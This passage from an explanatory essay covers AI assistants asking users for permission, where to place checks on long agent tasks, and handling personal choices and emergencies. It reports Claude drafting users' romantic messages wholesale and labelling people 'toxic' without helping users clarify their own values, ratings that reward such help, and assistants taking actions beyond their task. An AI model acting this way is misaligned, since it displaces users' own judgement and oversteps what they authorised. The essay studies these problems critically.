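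The difference from the group that approved everything is statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-review group is not after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan's data also can't show why people with their own rules approved more. Those most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt about it, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of the actions beyond the task went ahead in the group with their own rules, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything.

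Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of the help. No real money was at stake. The session took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether the group that saw the most prompts would still block the most actions after months of them.

Users may also approve actions they should reject. In the model-review group, the model referred all seven actions that went beyond the task to the users, who approved 46% of them, so a better detector could not have improved the result. In the flight example, if the traveller mistakenly approved 40% of unwanted changes, the value of asking about the non-refundable ticket would fall from $52 to $44. Asking would still be better than booking without permission, but it would protect him less than the formula implies.

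Narrower rules might work better. A rule such as "Never pay more than $50 extra for a non-refundable ticket" settles the matter in advance and still allows cheap changes. Yan suggests that an assistant could learn from repeated approvals and propose such rules, for example to allow messages to one person but ask about new recipients. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue, and an assistant that treated it as a preference could turn careless clicks into a permanent rule. The assistant should therefore show the user the proposed rule, with examples of what it would allow, and wait for a clear yes.

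### How often to check a long task

If an assistant gets each step right 90% of the time, it has only about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error. If the user checks only at the end and finds an error in step 2, the assistant has to redo nine steps. A check after step 5 would have reduced this to four, but every extra check takes time.

Zhou and colleagues turned this trade-off into a model that chooses the checks. They had noticed that people dealing with an agent's error first see that the result is wrong, then look for the step that caused it, tell the agent how to fix it, and wait while the agent redoes the work. If the user last checked step i and will next check step j, the expected time to finish the task is

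$$T(i,j)=t_{\text{confirm}}+P(\text{no error})\,V(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}P(\text{first error at }m)\,\big[D_m+C_m+R_m+V(m-1)\big].$$

Here t<sub>confirm</sub> is the time the check takes, and V(j) is the expected time to finish from step j when the remaining checks are placed to minimise it. If the first error was at step m, the user spends D<sub>m</sub> finding it and C<sub>m</sub> explaining the correction, and the agent spends R<sub>m</sub> redoing the steps from m to j. Solving the model backwards from the end of the task gives the checks that minimise the total expected time. There are more of them when the agent is unreliable or slow to redo its work, and fewer when checking takes the user a long time.

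Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when people checked at points set by the model and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The extra checks were preferred by 81% of participants. Almost all the time saved was in tasks with an error near the start, which the checks shortened by about 29%. The checks saved about 2% when the error came in the middle and made the task slightly slower when it came late.

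The experiment didn't include a group that confirmed every step, so it shows only that a few checks are better than one at the end. The agents' accuracy was fixed and known in advance. In real use, the model would need an estimate of the agent's accuracy at each step, and a website redesign could quickly make those estimates wrong.

The model counts only time, which is a bigger limitation for an assistant that spends money. In the model, buying the wrong flight would count as a step that takes a few seconds to redo. Zhou and colleagues say future versions should include costs such as the fee for changing a wrong flight, and they suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. The traveller's assistant could use their model to decide when to show him its progress, but it should always stop before the payment.

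### A message to a partner, a job offer

All these methods assume that an action is either right or wrong, but even a hotel booking can be hard to judge this way. One agent that Zhou and colleagues observed chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which wasn't clearly a mistake. Personal choices are even harder to judge, because the user may not know what she wants until she has thought about it.

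Some people let a chatbot do much of that thinking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of them from Anthropic, used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for chats that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, although rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships.

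Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to more than 100 exchanges in a single conversation. Claude supplied the text and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending each message. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. In other conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without first helping the user work out what mattered to them. Some users later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

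The study mostly measured potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did after a conversation, so it can't show how many people were happy with the message they sent. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore encourage the kind of help that some users regret. Sharma and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation, that people sometimes just want to let someone else decide.

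An assistant has good reasons to return such a choice to the user. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer. Only she knows how much she would miss her colleagues, and she will be the one doing the job. If she asks it to write a message to her partner, the choice of words also affects someone else. If the chatbot writes that she is ready to move in together and she isn't, her partner will make plans based on something she never meant.

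There are also good reasons to give her a plain answer. She asked for an opinion, and a friend would probably offer one. "Only you can decide" doesn't help if she has to reply to the employer by morning, and a long list of considerations may leave her more confused. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself. People often defer to those they trust, and whether this harms them depends on whether it leads to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit their values.

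The chatbot can often separate the parts of the question it can answer from the part she has to decide. Say the new job pays $9,000 a year more but adds 50 minutes to her journey each way. Over 220 working days, that is about 367 hours of extra travel, so she would earn about $25 before tax for each extra hour. The chatbot should tell her this directly. If she has already said that she wants more evenings with her children, it can add that it would turn the job down on this basis, but that working from home three days a week would change its answer. If she hasn't said what matters to her, it should ask before recommending anything.

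The chatbot could ask what she wants her partner to know, draft a short message from her answer, and leave her to edit and send it. This seems better than refusing to help or deciding for her what to say. Sharma and colleagues didn't compare different ways of answering, so we can't tell from their data whether this approach would lead to less regret.

The user's state of mind should also affect the answer. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and Sharma and colleagues found that potential and actual harm were both more common when factors like this were present. Someone calmly comparing two offers can accept or reject a blunt opinion, but someone who hasn't slept for three days and wants to resign tonight may need a reason to wait until tomorrow, and possibly a different kind of help.

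### When an everyday request changes midway

A request can start as an errand and turn into a medical or safety question, so an assistant that assesses only the first message will miss some dangers. The traveller might explain that he wants the earlier flight because his calf has been swollen since a long journey last week and he is now short of breath. He may have a blood clot that has reached his lungs. The assistant should stop the booking and tell him to call an ambulance, because even the earliest flight would delay his treatment.

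| Everyday request | What changes it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier flight | "My calf is swollen and I can't catch my breath." | Tell him to call an ambulance now |
| A low-carbohydrate meal plan | "I take insulin." | Advise her to ask her clinician about the dose before she changes her diet |
| A message to a partner | "I want her to know where everything is when I'm gone." | Ask directly whether he is thinking of suicide, and give him a crisis line if he is or doesn't answer clearly |
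| Clearing an inbox | An unread email from a clinic asks the user to phone today about a blood test | Alert the user immediately |

The inbox is the easiest of these to get wrong, because the user hasn't typed anything. She may have told the assistant to archive old emails and not to disturb her until it finished. Both instructions make sense for newsletters, but she wouldn't want either applied to the clinic's email.

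After an urgent change, the assistant also has an unfinished errand to deal with:

1. It pauses everything it hasn't yet done, including payments and scheduled messages.
2. It gives the urgent advice by itself, without flight times underneath.
3. If it hands the case to a professional, it puts the new information first. A summary that begins with a flight change could hide the breathlessness.
4. It tells the user where the errand stands, for example that he still has his original seat and hasn't paid for another.
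5. It goes back to the errand only when the danger has passed or the user no longer needs urgent help.

Permissions given for the errand shouldn't carry over to the emergency. The traveller may have let his assistant send messages about his trip, but that doesn't mean he wants it to tell his employer about his symptoms. The assistant can offer to let people know he will be late, and let him decide what to tell them.

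An assistant should not stop an errand at every mention of illness, such as a headache, because people would learn to dismiss its warnings, as they already dismiss permission prompts. It can carry on when someone booking a train writes "this deadline is killing me". If a remark could be serious, such as "when I'm gone" from someone about to travel for work, one question will usually settle it, and asking does far less harm than missing a suicidal user.

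The permission experiments are little help in judging how well assistants would detect such changes, because the tasks were errands, office work and a cooking game. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is a concern because a complicated booking can involve dozens of messages. A developer could run a separate check for danger on every new message and every document the assistant opens, so that detecting the swollen calf doesn't depend on the model that is comparing fares.
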